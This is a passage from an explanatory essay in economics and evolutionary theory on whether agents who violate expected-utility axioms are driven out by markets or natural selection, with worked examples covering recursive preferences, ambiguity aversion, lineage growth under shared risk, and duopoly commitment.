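In the standard model of an expected-utility trader, a single number determines how much she dislikes both risk and uneven consumption over time. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two in 1989. In their recursive preferences, γ measures aversion to risk and ρ measures aversion to uneven consumption.

A recursive trader is an ordinary EU trader if γ equals ρ. Otherwise, she cares about when she learns things, and no expected utility over consumption paths can represent that preference. Suppose a coin flip will decide how much she consumes next year, and she can't act on the result before then. An EU trader doesn't mind whether the coin is flipped tonight or in December, but a trader whose γ is higher than her ρ would pay to have it flipped tonight.

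Dindo's formulas let us compare such a trader with an EU trader. Suppose the economy's total resources either double (state A) or stay the same (state B) each period, with equal probability. Both traders know this and have a discount factor of 0.95. The recursive trader has a γ of 2 and a ρ of 1, while the EU trader's γ and ρ are both 2. They are equally averse to risk, so both divide their savings as if A had a probability of one-third. But the EU trader expects to be richer later and has a stronger dislike of uneven consumption over time, so she consumes more now. Her effective discount factor is never above about 0.82, while the recursive trader's is always 0.95. The recursive trader's wealth therefore grows by at least 15 percent relative to hers every period, and her share of total wealth shrinks toward zero.

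An EU trader with logarithmic utility would in turn drive out the recursive trader, because she would save just as much and would divide her savings according to the true odds. So the recursive trader, who violates EU, beats one EU trader and loses to another, although all three have the same beliefs and the same discount factor.

Recursive preferences also weaken the link between accuracy and survival. In one of Dindo's examples, two traders with these preferences compete in the same economy, both with a γ of 2 and a ρ of 1. One trader knows that A has a probability of 0.5 but vanishes against the other, who believes it is 0.7.

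The cause is the accurate trader's risk aversion. When she owns nearly everything, she invests as if A had a probability of 0.33, while the optimist invests as if it were 0.43. When the optimist owns nearly everything, the figures are 0.43 for the accurate trader and 0.54 for the optimist. In both cases, the optimist's effective belief is closer to the true probability because her optimism partly offsets her own risk aversion.

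If the optimist believes that A has a probability of 0.8, both traders survive. When either trader has almost no wealth left, she invests as if the probability were exactly 0.5, so she recovers. In another of Dindo's examples, with much lower risk aversion and a mild pessimist, either trader may end up with everything, depending on how events unfold.

None of this happens between EU traders who share the same preferences. If γ and ρ were both 2, the optimist whose belief is 0.7 would still have the better portfolio, but she would save less than the accurate trader, who would gain on her at 0.0436 a period. Expected utility links saving and portfolio choice so that their combined effect always favours the trader with more accurate beliefs, even when one of them favours the other trader.

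Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found similar results in a continuous-time model. When γ is higher than ρ, traders with less accurate beliefs dominate traders with more accurate beliefs, or coexist with them, for broad ranges of plausible parameter values.

A lecture on the paper, QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, gives a simple reason why coexistence requires non-EU preferences. For each of the two traders, we can calculate how fast her position tends to recover when she has almost nothing left, with a negative number if it tends to get even worse. The two rates always add up to

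(difference in optimism)² × (1/ρ − 1/γ).

If γ equals ρ, the two traders' recovery rates add up to zero, so they can't both be positive and the traders can't both recover. If γ is higher than ρ, the sum is positive and both rates can be positive.

In Borovička's model and in Dindo's examples with wrong beliefs, both traders violate expected utility in the same way, so the violation itself gives neither an advantage. These models do show that accurate beliefs protect a trader less reliably among non-EU traders than among EU traders.

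Models of loss aversion are less favourable to non-EU traders. A loss-averse investor weighs a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If she gives losses twice the weight, she refuses the even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 is negative. The Kelly bettor takes the bet, and his wealth grows by 2 percent a round on average.

In a 2015 paper, David Easley and Liyan Yang modeled a market with a loss-averse investor and an investor with recursive preferences who isn't loss-averse. According to Dindo, the loss-averse investor vanishes because her portfolio is further from the one that maximizes long-run growth. She can survive and dominate only if she saves more than her rival. The rival doesn't necessarily maximize expected utility, so this result is mainly evidence that loss aversion is costly.

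### Ambiguity aversion in a laboratory market

In *Ambiguity and Asset Prices* (2006), Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues created a small version of these markets in the laboratory. About 30 people at a time traded three securities, each paying out if the experimenters drew a ball of a particular colour from an urn that started with 18 balls. Subjects knew the number of balls of one colour, but not how the rest were divided between the other two. The experimenters didn't replace the balls they drew, so subjects learned little about the unknown mix. Subjects earned about $45 on average, and some earned nothing.

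Some subjects behaved like EU maximizers who started with equal probabilities for the unknown colours. Others avoided ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities over a range of prices, as Mia does when a claim on A costs between 50 and 70 cents.

This affects the other traders, because someone must hold whatever the ambiguity-averse traders refuse. Suppose a market has 90 units of one ambiguous security and 150 of the other. If 20 ambiguity-averse traders hold four units of each, the other ten traders are left with 10 units of the scarce security and 70 of the plentiful one. That is a ratio of one to seven, compared with three to five in the market as a whole. They will accept such lopsided portfolios only if the plentiful security is cheap enough.

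Bossaerts and colleagues found both effects. Holdings were more extreme than in similar sessions where subjects knew the exact mix of balls, and prices sometimes had an order that no single EU investor could have produced. (If investors share the same beliefs and maximize expected utility, the security that pays when there is least to go round should cost the most relative to its probability.)

The experiment doesn't test who would survive, because the experimenters took back all securities after each draw and gave out a fresh supply. Doing well in one period therefore didn't give a subject more to invest in the next. The only selection came from a rule barring anyone whose total earnings stayed negative for more than two periods in a row, which removed about three people per session. The results show that ambiguity-averse people can affect prices over a few hours, which is compatible with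 Condie's result that maxmin traders eventually stop affecting them.

### Does saving do all the work?

Guerdijkova and Sciubba's smooth traders win because they save more, but an EU trader can save more too. An EU trader with a discount factor of 0.961 would match the square-root trader in the table, and one with a factor of 0.97 would drive her out of the market. As the previous section explained, nobody can outgrow an EU trader with logarithmic utility and true beliefs who saves as large a share of her wealth as anyone else. On this view, the market favors traders who save more, and incoherence is one of the reasons traders do so.

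This objection describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't show that violating expected utility leads to ruin. In Guerdjikova and Sciubba's model, the traders can have the same beliefs, discount factor and attitude to risk, and differ only in whether they are averse to ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion makes the winners save more. If their win doesn't count because it came from saving more, then Ann's win over Mia shouldn't count either, because it came from holding a better portfolio. A maxmin trader whose range started at 0.6 would hold that same portfolio if there were enough aggregate risk.

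The square-root trader's advantage in the table is equivalent to a discount factor about 1.2 percent higher. If investors' discount factors differ by more than that, patience will often determine who survives, whatever their attitudes to ambiguity.

The non-EU traders in Condie's and in Guerdijkova and Sciubba's models also foresee their later preferences correctly and never want to abandon a plan. Many real people may not be this consistent. Guerdijkova and Sciubba mention another version of smooth ambiguity aversion, in which traders do want to change their plans as time passes, but leave open whether such traders would survive.

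## Does natural selection produce expected-utility maximizers?

If natural selection shaped attitudes to risk and favors coherent preferences, animals and people should have inherited preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Economists and biologists have found conditions under which this happens, and others under which an animal that maximizes its own expected number of offspring belongs to a lineage that dies out.

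### When each animal draws separately

Most of these models describe an animal that reproduces asexually, has all its offspring at one age and then dies. Its offspring inherit its way of choosing, and animals that inherit the same way of choosing form a lineage.

Suppose every member of a lineage has an even chance of having 1 or 4 offspring. If their outcomes are independent, the risk is idiosyncratic. In a large lineage, about half the members have 1 offspring and half have 4, so the lineage multiplies by about 2.5 every generation. Only the mean matters, so an even chance of 0 or 5 offspring would do just as well.

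Animals choose between foods or shelters rather than directly between numbers of offspring. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) showed that in a fixed environment, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, and that this type's choices between commodities obey expected utility theory. The utility of a commodity is the number of offspring an animal can expect from it. Suppose an animal has no offspring if it finds no food, 2 if it finds one meal, and 3 if it finds four meals. It prefers a guaranteed meal, which gives 2 expected offspring, to a coin flip between four meals and none, which gives 1.5, even though the coin flip offers twice as much food on average. The animal dislikes risk because additional meals add fewer offspring than the first, and its preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory.

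Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that animals care about food, even though only offspring count, because an animal has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, while option B reverses these odds. An animal that tries each option once and keeps the one that did better, choosing at random after a tie, ends up with A only two-thirds of the time. Animals that learn this way average 1.56 offspring from the option they keep. An animal born with a preference for A averages 1.67, so after ten generations its descendants would be about twice as numerous as a learner's. An inherited utility function draws on the experience of many ancestors, and the animal can apply it to local conditions that those ancestors never met.

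### When everyone shares the draw

Now suppose the lineage faces aggregate risk, with the weather determining whether every member has 1 offspring or every member has 4. One bad generation and one good one together multiply the lineage by 4, so over the long run it typically grows by a factor of 2 per generation. As with the gamble on one's entire wealth in the first section, the average logarithm of the growth factor determines long-run growth.

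| Gamble | Draw | Mean offspring | Growth factor per generation | Typical growth over ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | Separate | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9,537-fold |
| 1 or 4 | Shared | 2.5 | 2 | 1,024-fold |
| 1 or 5 | Shared | 3 | 2.24 | 3,125-fold |

Any single animal would do better with the 1-or-5 gamble than with the separate 1-or-4 gamble, because its chance of having only 1 offspring is the same and it has 5 instead of 4 if it is lucky. But a lineage that takes the 1-or-4 gamble separately grows faster in the long run. The lineage that takes the 1-or-5 gamble has a 38 percent chance of being larger after ten generations, but only about a 10 percent chance after a hundred.

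Selection can therefore favour animals that choose a stochastically dominated gamble, as Robson pointed out. The rank-dependent agents described earlier never choose one, even though they violate independence. Choosing a dominated gamble looks like a mistake if we consider only the animal's own offspring, because the advantage depends on whether other members of its lineage will have the same luck.

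Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the general formula. Suppose environment s occurs with probability πₛ, and members of a lineage have mₛ offspring on average in that environment. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

π₁ ln m₁ + π₂ ln m₂ + …

The fastest-growing type is neutral towards separate risks, because they affect only the averages inside the logarithms, and averse to shared risks, because the logarithm is concave. Ruixun Zhang, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo found the same contrast in *The origin of risk aversion* (2014). In their model of a choice between two options, selection produces risk neutrality if reproductive risk is independent across individuals and risk aversion if it is correlated. They also found that different environments produce different utility functions.

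Risk aversion alone doesn't violate expected utility. If every risk were shared and animals always had to pick one option outright, the fastest-growing type would be an EU maximizer whose utility was the logarithm of its number of offspring. But when animals face both shared and separate risks, the fastest-growing type is no longer an EU maximizer that cares about its own offspring. Such an agent must give the same value to two gambles with the same odds and prizes. The fastest-growing type values an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring at 2.5 offspring if each animal's draw is separate and at 2 if the draw is shared.

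### Flipping a coin

The violation is easier to see when animals can randomize. Robson describes an example that William Cooper and Robert Kaplan discussed in 1982. Each autumn, an animal's coat either turns white or stays dark, before anyone can tell whether the winter will be snowy or clear. Suppose white animals have 4 offspring after a snowy winter and none after a clear one, dark animals have the reverse, and both kinds of winter are equally likely.

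An all-white lineage of animals dies out in the first winter without snow, and an all-dark lineage in the first winter with snow. If each animal in a third lineage instead has an independent 50% chance of turning white, then each winter half of them have the right coat and leave 4 offspring each, so the lineage doubles every year.

All three kinds of animal have 2 offspring on average, and their lineages have the same mean growth. But the white lineage's mean comes entirely from the small chance that every winter is snowy.

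By independence, an animal that is indifferent between white and dark must also be indifferent between either coat and a coin flip between them. But the type that spreads prefers the coin flip, and it does so even when one coat has a higher expected number of offspring. Suppose white animals have 4.4 offspring after a snowy winter instead of 4. An EU animal that maximizes its own expected number of offspring always turns white, since it expects 2.2 offspring as white and 2 as dark. Its lineage still dies out in the first clear winter. The fastest-growing lineage keeps flipping a fair coin and multiplies by about 2.1 a year. It therefore strictly prefers a lottery between two options to both of the options, which no EU agent does.

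Randomizing also helps with the earlier pair of gambles. If each member has a one-third chance of taking the shared 1-or-5 gamble and otherwise takes the 1-or-4 gamble separately, the lineage multiplies by 2 in bad generations and 3.33 in good ones. Its growth factor is 2.58, higher than with either gamble alone.

If three winters in four are snowy, the white-or-dark lineage grows fastest when each animal turns white with probability 3/4. An animal that always turned white would average 3 offspring, while one that matches its chances to the weather averages only 2.5. Psychologists call the second pattern probability matching. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) argues that selection under shared risk explains it, along with randomization and several other behaviours found in species from ants to humans. *To maximize or randomize?* adds that people can't necessarily tell shared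 risks from separate ones in everyday decisions. They might then match probabilities even in games like the paper's, where each player's outcome is independent and matching only costs money.

Theodore Bergstrom's squirrel example, which Robson also describes, shows that a rare danger can still matter to natural selection. Storing nuts is dangerous, and only half the squirrels that try to store enough for a long winter survive the autumn. Three-quarters survive if they store only enough for a short winter, but they all die if the winter is long. When long winters come once in a hundred years, a squirrel that stores little has a 74 percent chance of surviving the year, compared with 50 percent for one that stores a lot. A lineage whose members all maximize their own chance of survival will therefore store little, and it is certain to die out eventually. In the fastest-growing lineage, each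 squirrel has a 3 percent chance of storing enough for a long winter. This lowers the average squirrel's chance of surviving the year by less than 1 percentage point, and it allows a few members to survive a long winter.

None of this would happen if the animals could foresee the winter. They would all grow the right coat, and the lineage would quadruple every year. Robson and Robalino show more generally that a type that adapts to visible changes in its environment outgrows types that don't, and that it does so by maximizing expected offspring in each environment. Aggregate risk leads to violations of expected utility only to the extent that the animals can't foresee changes in their environment.

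### A population with mixed attitudes

A lineage can also spread its risks without individuals randomizing their choices, if its members differ in how cautious they are. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider animals that can have either 1 offspring for certain or a shared gamble on 4 or 0.25. (A quarter of an offspring means an average of one for every four animals.) If they all play safe or all gamble, the population stays the same size in the long run. If half gamble and the rest play safe, the population multiplies by 2.5 or 0.625 each generation, which gives a long-run growth factor of 1.25.

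In the best possible mix, the boldest animals are risk-neutral. The most cautious animals value a shared gamble at its harmonic mean, about 0.47 in this example, and the rest fall in between. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million generations, each with a new choice between a safe option and a shared gamble, and compared several populations with the theoretical best.

| Population | Growth factor lost per generation |
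|---|---|
| All risk-neutral | 7.7% |
| All with logarithmic utility | 2.1% |
| All valuing gambles at their harmonic mean | 7.6% |
| EU maximizers with evenly spread risk aversion | 0.14% |

The animals in the last population have levels of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, spread evenly from 0 to 2. A level of 0 is risk neutrality, 1 is logarithmic utility, and 2 corresponds to the harmonic mean. Each animal's choices about shared risk obey the axioms, and the population as a whole does nearly as well as possible.

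The animals between the two extremes would have to violate independence to do as well as possible. The median animal prefers 3 offspring for certain to a gamble with a 3/4 chance of 1.5 and a 1/4 chance of 20. But its preference reverses if we mix both options equally with a gamble that gives an even chance of 10 or 15. An EU lineage, which avoids such violations, would grow only 0.14 percent less per generation, but a perfectly adapted lineage would still double in size relative to it about every 500 generations.

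Mixed attitudes therefore weaken the case that selection produces incoherent animals, but they don't remove it. Heller and Nehama assume that all the animals are neutral towards separate risks, however cautious they are about shared ones. An animal with logarithmic utility for shared risk still values the same odds and prizes differently depending on whether other animals share the risk, so no single utility function over its own offspring represents all its choices. The benefit of mixing also depends on the mix reappearing in every generation. If daughters copied their mothers' exact attitude to risk, the bold and the cautious would become separate lineages, each growing at its own rate.

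### Overlapping generations

In these models, the whole population breeds at the same moment. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, instead let births and deaths happen continuously. Unlike the earlier models, theirs implies that when ordinary changes in the environment raise or lower birth and death rates, the best attitude to this risk takes the form of expected utility and is the same whether the risk is idiosyncratic or aggregate.

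Suppose a population grows at 2 percent a year in bad times and 6 percent in good times, and both are equally common. Its long-run average growth rate is 4 percent, the same as if, at every moment, a freshly chosen half of the animals grew at 2 percent and the rest at 6 percent. Shared risk doesn't slow long-run growth here because the population multiplies by a factor very close to 1 over a very short interval, and the logarithm is almost a straight line near 1.

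The difference between aggregate and individual risk matters again for natural disasters, which reduce the population all at once. If a storm gives each animal a separate even chance of dying, half the population survives, but if one draw decides for all of them, there is an even chance that none survive. Robatto and Szentes found that the best attitude toward such risks does not fit expected utility and is less tolerant of aggregate risk than of individual risk.

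Robson and Robalino report that in a 2019 paper, Robson and Larry Samuelson extended the continuous-breeding model to animals whose fertility depends on age. They found that the two kinds of risk generally differ again, and that separate risk is usually, though not always, better for the lineage. In the extreme case where animals breed at only one age, the results are essentially those of the original model. Since humans can't have children until their teens, the original model may not be far wrong for them.

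Robson and Robalino conclude that theory alone can't decide the question, and they describe an experiment that Robalino ran with Ryan Oprea. Subjects could stack up to 50 boxes and earned money for each one, but got nothing if a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average. They took less risk when 30 other people faced the same laser shot with the same stack. They were also more cautious when the others had already chosen their own stacks, so reluctance to gamble with other people's money may not fully explain the caution. The extra caution disappeared in a third version, where the subject's stack hung from the ceiling so that she tended to win when the others lost.

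An EU agent who cares only about her own winnings would choose the same stack every time. The extra caution was statistically significant but small, about the size of the usual difference in caution between men and women. Sharing a risk with 30 strangers has a negligible effect on the growth of a large population, so the evolutionary explanation works only if people apply an inherited rule of thumb outside the conditions in which it evolved.

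### Small populations

Separate risks average out only in a large population. Suppose two animals compete for places in the next generation. One has 1 offspring for certain, and the other has an even chance of 0 or 2. The gambler's offspring make up either none of the next generation or two-thirds of it, so its average share is one-third, compared with one-half if it also had 1 offspring for certain. If the gambler has 99 cautious competitors instead of one, its average share is 0.99 percent instead of 1 percent, so the disadvantage almost disappears.

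In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), Hintze, Olson and colleagues simulated this effect. Each agent inherited its probability of winning a single gamble, and a win paid 1 divided by that probability. An agent with a probability of 0.5 could win 2, while one with 0.1 could win 10, so every gamble paid 1 on average. If selection had favored neither safer nor riskier gambles, the inherited probability would have averaged 0.5 at the end. In populations of 100, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations. In populations of 5,000 or more, the agents evolved little or no risk aversion.

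Large populations evolved risk aversion when Hintze and colleagues divided them into small groups. With 128 groups of 128 agents, this happened regardless of the rate of migration between groups. They suggest that early humans, who probably lived in groups of about 150, evolved caution in this way about rare events that greatly affected reproduction, such as competition for mates. Risk aversion did not evolve when the gamble made little difference to an agent's total payoff.

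Unlike coin-flipping, this kind of caution is consistent with expected utility. If the number of offspring that other animals have is fixed, each additional offspring adds less to an animal's share of the next generation. An animal that maximizes its expected share therefore maximizes expected utility, with a utility function that is concave in its number of offspring.

### Pessimism and ambiguity aversion

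Price and Jones, in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* (2020), argue that selection could also explain why people distort probabilities, as in rank-dependent utility. They begin with herders in the dry north of Kenya, where goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, but most households keep both animals. A household with mostly camels has a nearly 70 percent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4 percent for one that keeps only goats.

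In Price and Jones's model, animals can't perceive long-run growth, so they judge options by average fertility or survival. These averages overstate an option's value when results vary with the environment. For small variations, the long-run growth rate falls below the logarithm of the average growth factor by an amount proportional to the variance. Price and Jones propose that selection corrects the error by making animals give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. This pessimism allows a rank-dependent agent to make Allais's choices.

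But selection could make the same correction with a more concave utility function, which wouldn't violate any axiom. In the simplest kind of lineage, this would also be more accurate. A shared gamble with equal chances of 1 or 4 offspring has a true growth factor of 2. To value it correctly, a pessimist has to give the better outcome a weight of 0.33. With the same odds, the right weight is 0.31 for a gamble on 1 or 5 and 0.48 for one on 1 or 1.21. No fixed rule for distorting probabilities gets all three right, because the probabilities are the same each time, but logarithmic utility does. Price and Jones rule out this correction by assuming that an animal's utility function can represent only how consumption affects fertility and survival, and cannot also adjust for a changing environment. If brains work that way, pessimistic weights could evolve as an approximation.

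The growth-rate principle doesn't produce Allais's choices by itself. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, apply it to the ticket problem from the first section and add a number between 0 and 1 for how much attention a person gives to the decision. With full attention she maximizes the geometric mean of her outcomes, and as her attention falls to zero she becomes risk-neutral. Someone who starts with $14,000 takes the sure $2,400 if her attention is above 0.843, and takes the 33-ticket bet over the 34-ticket bet if it is below that, so she makes both of Allais's choices only if she pays more attention to the first pair than to the second. With any fixed level of attention, she is an ordinary EU agent with a logarithmic utility function, so the explanation depends on a change in attention that the model doesn't derive.

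Aggregate risk can explain ambiguity aversion more directly. Philipp Sadowski and Todd Sarver have also proposed an evolutionary explanation for it. Suppose winning a bet means 4 offspring and losing means 1. With a familiar bet, each member of a lineage has a separate 50 percent chance of winning, and the lineage multiplies by 2.5 each generation. With an unfamiliar bet, the chance is either 80 percent for everyone in that generation or 20 percent for everyone, and nobody knows which. Members then average either 3.4 or 1.6 offspring, and the lineage's long-run growth factor is 2.33 per generation.

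A single animal has a 50 percent chance of winning whether the odds are known or unknown, but a type that prefers known odds grows faster. Robson's formula has the same form as the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, with the logarithm as its concave function. This explanation requires the unknown odds to be the same for the whole lineage. If every animal had its own unfamiliar bet, good and bad odds would cancel out. A person who avoids the unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn experiment gains no such advantage, because the make-up of the urn affects almost nobody else.

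### Is the lineage the real maximizer?

One can reply that the lineage is an expected-utility maximizer in all these cases. Each generation, the lineage multiplies by some factor, and the types with the highest expected logarithm of that factor spread. If we treat the factor as the outcome and its logarithm as the utility, the lineage's choices obey every expected-utility axiom.

The coat example, for instance, no longer violates independence. For the lineage, turning white is a gamble that multiplies its numbers by 4 or by 0, and so is staying dark. A mixture of these two gambles would be a single coin flip that decides the colour of every animal, which would be just as disastrous as either gamble alone. When each animal flips its own coin, the lineage instead doubles for certain, so preferring this to either gamble doesn't violate independence.

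The reply is correct, and it doesn't require the members to cooperate or even to know about each other. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, argue that individuals with highly correlated risks will look as though they form groups, even if each acts on its own. But the reply shows only that the lineage is coherent. The individual animal chooses the coat or the meal, and the individual makes the trades in a money pump argument. An animal whose coin has just come up white would still rather flip again than accept white, like the son in Machina's story who wanted a second coin toss for the treat.

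A second version of the reply applies to the animals themselves. Alan Grafen and Philip Curry, among others, have shown that long-run growth can be highest when individuals maximize their expected relative success, which is their own number of offspring divided by the population's average. Suppose three-quarters of the animals have turned white. The average number of offspring is then 3 after a snowy winter and 1 after a clear one. A white animal has an expected relative success of ½ × 4/3, or 0.67, and a dark one has ½ × 4/1, or 2. An animal that maximizes expected relative success will therefore stay dark, which moves the population back towards an even split.

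These animals maximize expected utility if we count relative success as the outcome. This is a better defence than adding regret to Allais's outcomes, because selection depends on relative success. However, Heller and Nehama object that the animals would need to know how everyone else was behaving, which they consider implausible for most of our evolutionary past. Also, once the population is evenly split, both coats are equally good, so something other than the animals' preferences has to keep the split even.

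Neither version helps an animal that maximizes its expected number of offspring. It obeys all the axioms and wants what selection seems to reward, but under shared risk its lineage can become negligible in size relative to one whose members violate independence. Suppose such an animal offers its separate 1-or-4 gamble for another animal's shared 1-or-5 gamble, and the other accepts. The EU animal gains half an expected offspring. But if both lineages make this trade in every generation, the EU lineage multiplies by 2.24 each time in the long run and the other by 2.5.

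## Can violating expected utility pay when others respond to it?

Competitors can adjust to the kind of agent they face, whereas the weather doesn't depend on an animal's coat and the odds don't depend on a small investor's attitude to risk. Sellers who know a buyer's weaknesses can use them against her, as we saw earlier. In other situations, an agent known for making strange decisions does well because others give way.

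### Two firms and an optimist

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output. An ordinary firm maximizes its profit, so if it expects its rival to produce r, it produces (12 − r)/2. Two ordinary firms each produce 4 and earn 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

Suppose an extreme optimist replaces one of them. It judges each output by the best case, in which its rival produces nothing. An output of q would then earn (12 − q)q, which is highest when q is 6, so the optimist produces 6. An ordinary rival who sees that it faces an optimist produces 3. The price is then 3, so the optimist earns 18 and the rival earns 9. Two optimists produce 12 between them, which drives the price to zero.

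| Profit of | Against an ordinary firm | Against an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 16 | 9 |
| Optimist | 18 | 0 |

Suppose many firms meet in random pairs, and the type with the higher average profit spreads. If a share x of firms are optimists, an optimist averages 18(1 − x) and an ordinary firm averages 16(1 − x) + 9x. Optimists spread when x is below 2/11 and decline when it is above, so the two types coexist. At x = 2/11, both average about 14.7, less than the 16 that every firm earned before the optimists arrived.

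The optimist violates expected utility because no probabilities fit the way it values bets. It would value a bet that its rival will produce nothing as if it were sure to win, and would do the same for a bet that its rival will produce something. In this market, however, two kinds of EU agent would behave exactly as it does. One is certain, wrongly, that its rival will produce nothing. The other has correct beliefs but maximizes its own profit minus its rival's, which is (12 − q − r)(q − r) and is highest at q = 6 whatever the rival produces.

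The optimist earns 18 because its rival expects it to produce 6. A spiteful firm with coherent preferences would earn the same. Most research on this subject is about agents like the spiteful firm, which have unusual goals but obey the expected-utility axioms.

### Getting ahead at a rival's expense

If the rival can't tell that it faces an optimist, it still produces 4. The optimist produces 6, the price is 2, and the optimist earns 12 while the rival earns 8. Optimism has lowered the optimist's profit by 4 and the rival's by 8.

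Whether the optimist spreads depends on which firms it competes with for growth. Suppose there are 1,000 separate markets like this one, and only one of the 2,000 firms is an optimist. The average profit is 15.99 and the optimist earns 12, so a process that compares all the firms will work against it. But if investors compare only the two firms in the optimist's market and move their money to the more profitable one, the optimist grows at its rival's expense.

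Schaffer pointed out that a firm with market power may sacrifice profit to hurt its rivals, and turned this idea into a definition of stability for small populations. In the definition, as explained in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance* (Schipper, 2020), everyone plays the same game together, and all but one take the same action. That action is stable if the player who does something else never earns more than the others. Producing 4 fails this test, because a firm that switches to 6 earns 12 while the other earns 8. Producing 6 passes it. For example, if both firms produce 6 and one cuts back to 3, its profit rises from 0 to 9, but the other firm's rises from 0 to 18.

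Imitation can have the same effect. In Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, firms copy whichever firm did best in the previous period and occasionally experiment. Suppose two firms each produce 4 units, and one then tries 6. It earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it and both firms' profits fall to zero. A firm that later tries 3 earns half as much as its rival, so it goes back to 6.

### The value of commitment

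The idea that someone can end up better off by wanting something other than her own gain is older than these models. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) trace it at least to Thomas Schelling's discussion of the value of being committed to a decision rule, and they cite Robert Frank's argument that emotions can serve as commitments. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and a second person either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the proposer knows that the second person cares only about money, he can offer her $1. If he knows that she is too proud to take less than $4, he will offer $4. Her preferences are coherent, since she values her pride at more than $3.

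Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992 to study how such dispositions spread. The modeler assigns each type its own preferences and works out how the types behave when they meet. Each type then grows according to its material payoff, regardless of how well its preferences are satisfied. Pride, for example, adds nothing to that payoff directly, but it spreads if it earns proud agents enough money.

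Heifetz and colleagues studied games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, and distortions that make a player maximize something slightly different from her material payoff. They proved that for almost every such game and almost every kind of distortion, some amount of the distortion raises the player's material payoff, provided that the other players can see it. Selection that favours higher payoffs therefore won't lead to a population of only payoff maximizers.

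To see why, suppose a firm in our market values each unit it sells at 0.1 on top of the profit. In equilibrium it produces 4.067 instead of 4. If its rival still produced 4, this would cost the firm only 0.004, because profit barely changes near its maximum. But the rival sees that the firm is keener to sell and cuts its own output to 3.967, which brings the firm another 0.136. For small distortions, the loss from acting on the wrong goal is tiny compared with the effect of the rival's response. If that response hurts the firm, as it would here if the firm slightly disliked selling, the opposite distortion would help.

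A firm facing an ordinary rival earns the most if it values each sale at an extra 3, a bonus that leads it to produce 6 and earn 18, just as the optimist does. Heifetz and colleagues show that if all firms can have such tastes, in markets like this one where the products differ slightly, the population settles at a positive bonus. With identical products, no firm can earn more by changing its bonus when all have a bonus of 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, well below the 16 that ordinary firms earn with each other.

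The theorem depends on small changes in goals producing small changes in behaviour, so it doesn't cover games with only a few possible moves or equilibria where players are already at the limit of what they can do. It also doesn't show that incoherence itself is an advantage, because Heifetz and colleagues' players all maximize a utility function. Selection just fails to favour those who care only about material payoff.

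### When types are hidden

Commitment works only if others know about it. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, calls this the main difficulty with the indirect evolutionary approach. If nobody can recognize types, every type faces the same mix of opponents' actions. The type whose actions come closest to maximizing material payoff then earns the most.

Suppose optimists have reached 2/11 of the population in our market when firms lose the ability to tell which rivals are optimists. Ordinary firms now choose the same output, 3.87, against every rival and earn an average profit of 15.0. Optimists average 10.5 and start to disappear.

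Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) studies randomly paired players who see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability. If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. In our market, the efficient outcome is for each firm to produce 3 and earn 18. Suppose all firms produce 4, and a new type appears that produces 3 with its own kind and 4 with everyone else. On average it earns more than the 16 the others earn, so it spreads. The sales-minded firms ended up with only 11.52 because we allowed them just one kind of distortion, which couldn't produce this cooperation.

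If preferences are always hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, as when both firms produce 4. Any such equilibrium is then stable if each player would strictly lose by leaving it. Both conclusions mostly still hold if preferences become slightly visible. But Dekel and colleagues found that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden may stop being stable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences. *A note on evolution of preferences* argues that this depends on the occasional glimpse being fully accurate. If players instead receive signals that reveal almost nothing about each other's preferences, all these equilibria remain stable, however often the signals arrive.

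Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, also compared visible with hidden types. An earlier version of the paper reports that when types are hidden, preferences for one's own material payoff are globally stable in a large set of environments. When types are visible and people interact in small groups, concern for how others are doing can displace these self-interested preferences.

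Distorted goals can survive even if rivals recognize them imperfectly. They do in one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, where players see each other's goals with a random error of limited size. If the error is never more than 1, a firm with a bonus of 3 always appears to have a bonus of at least 2. No ordinary firm could appear that way, so its rivals know that it isn't ordinary. Rivals may also learn how a firm behaves without knowing anything about its preferences. After several rounds against a firm that always produces 6, an ordinary firm can discover that producing 3 is its best reply.

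Unusual goals can also survive among strangers if those who share them meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that the stable type then combines self-interest with a moral rule, which is to do what would be best if everyone did the same. In our market, purely self-interested firms each produce 4, and firms that follow only the moral rule each produce 3. Firms that weight the two equally each produce 3.43 and earn 17.6. These firms also have coherent preferences, though profit isn't their only aim.

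### Optimism and pessimism

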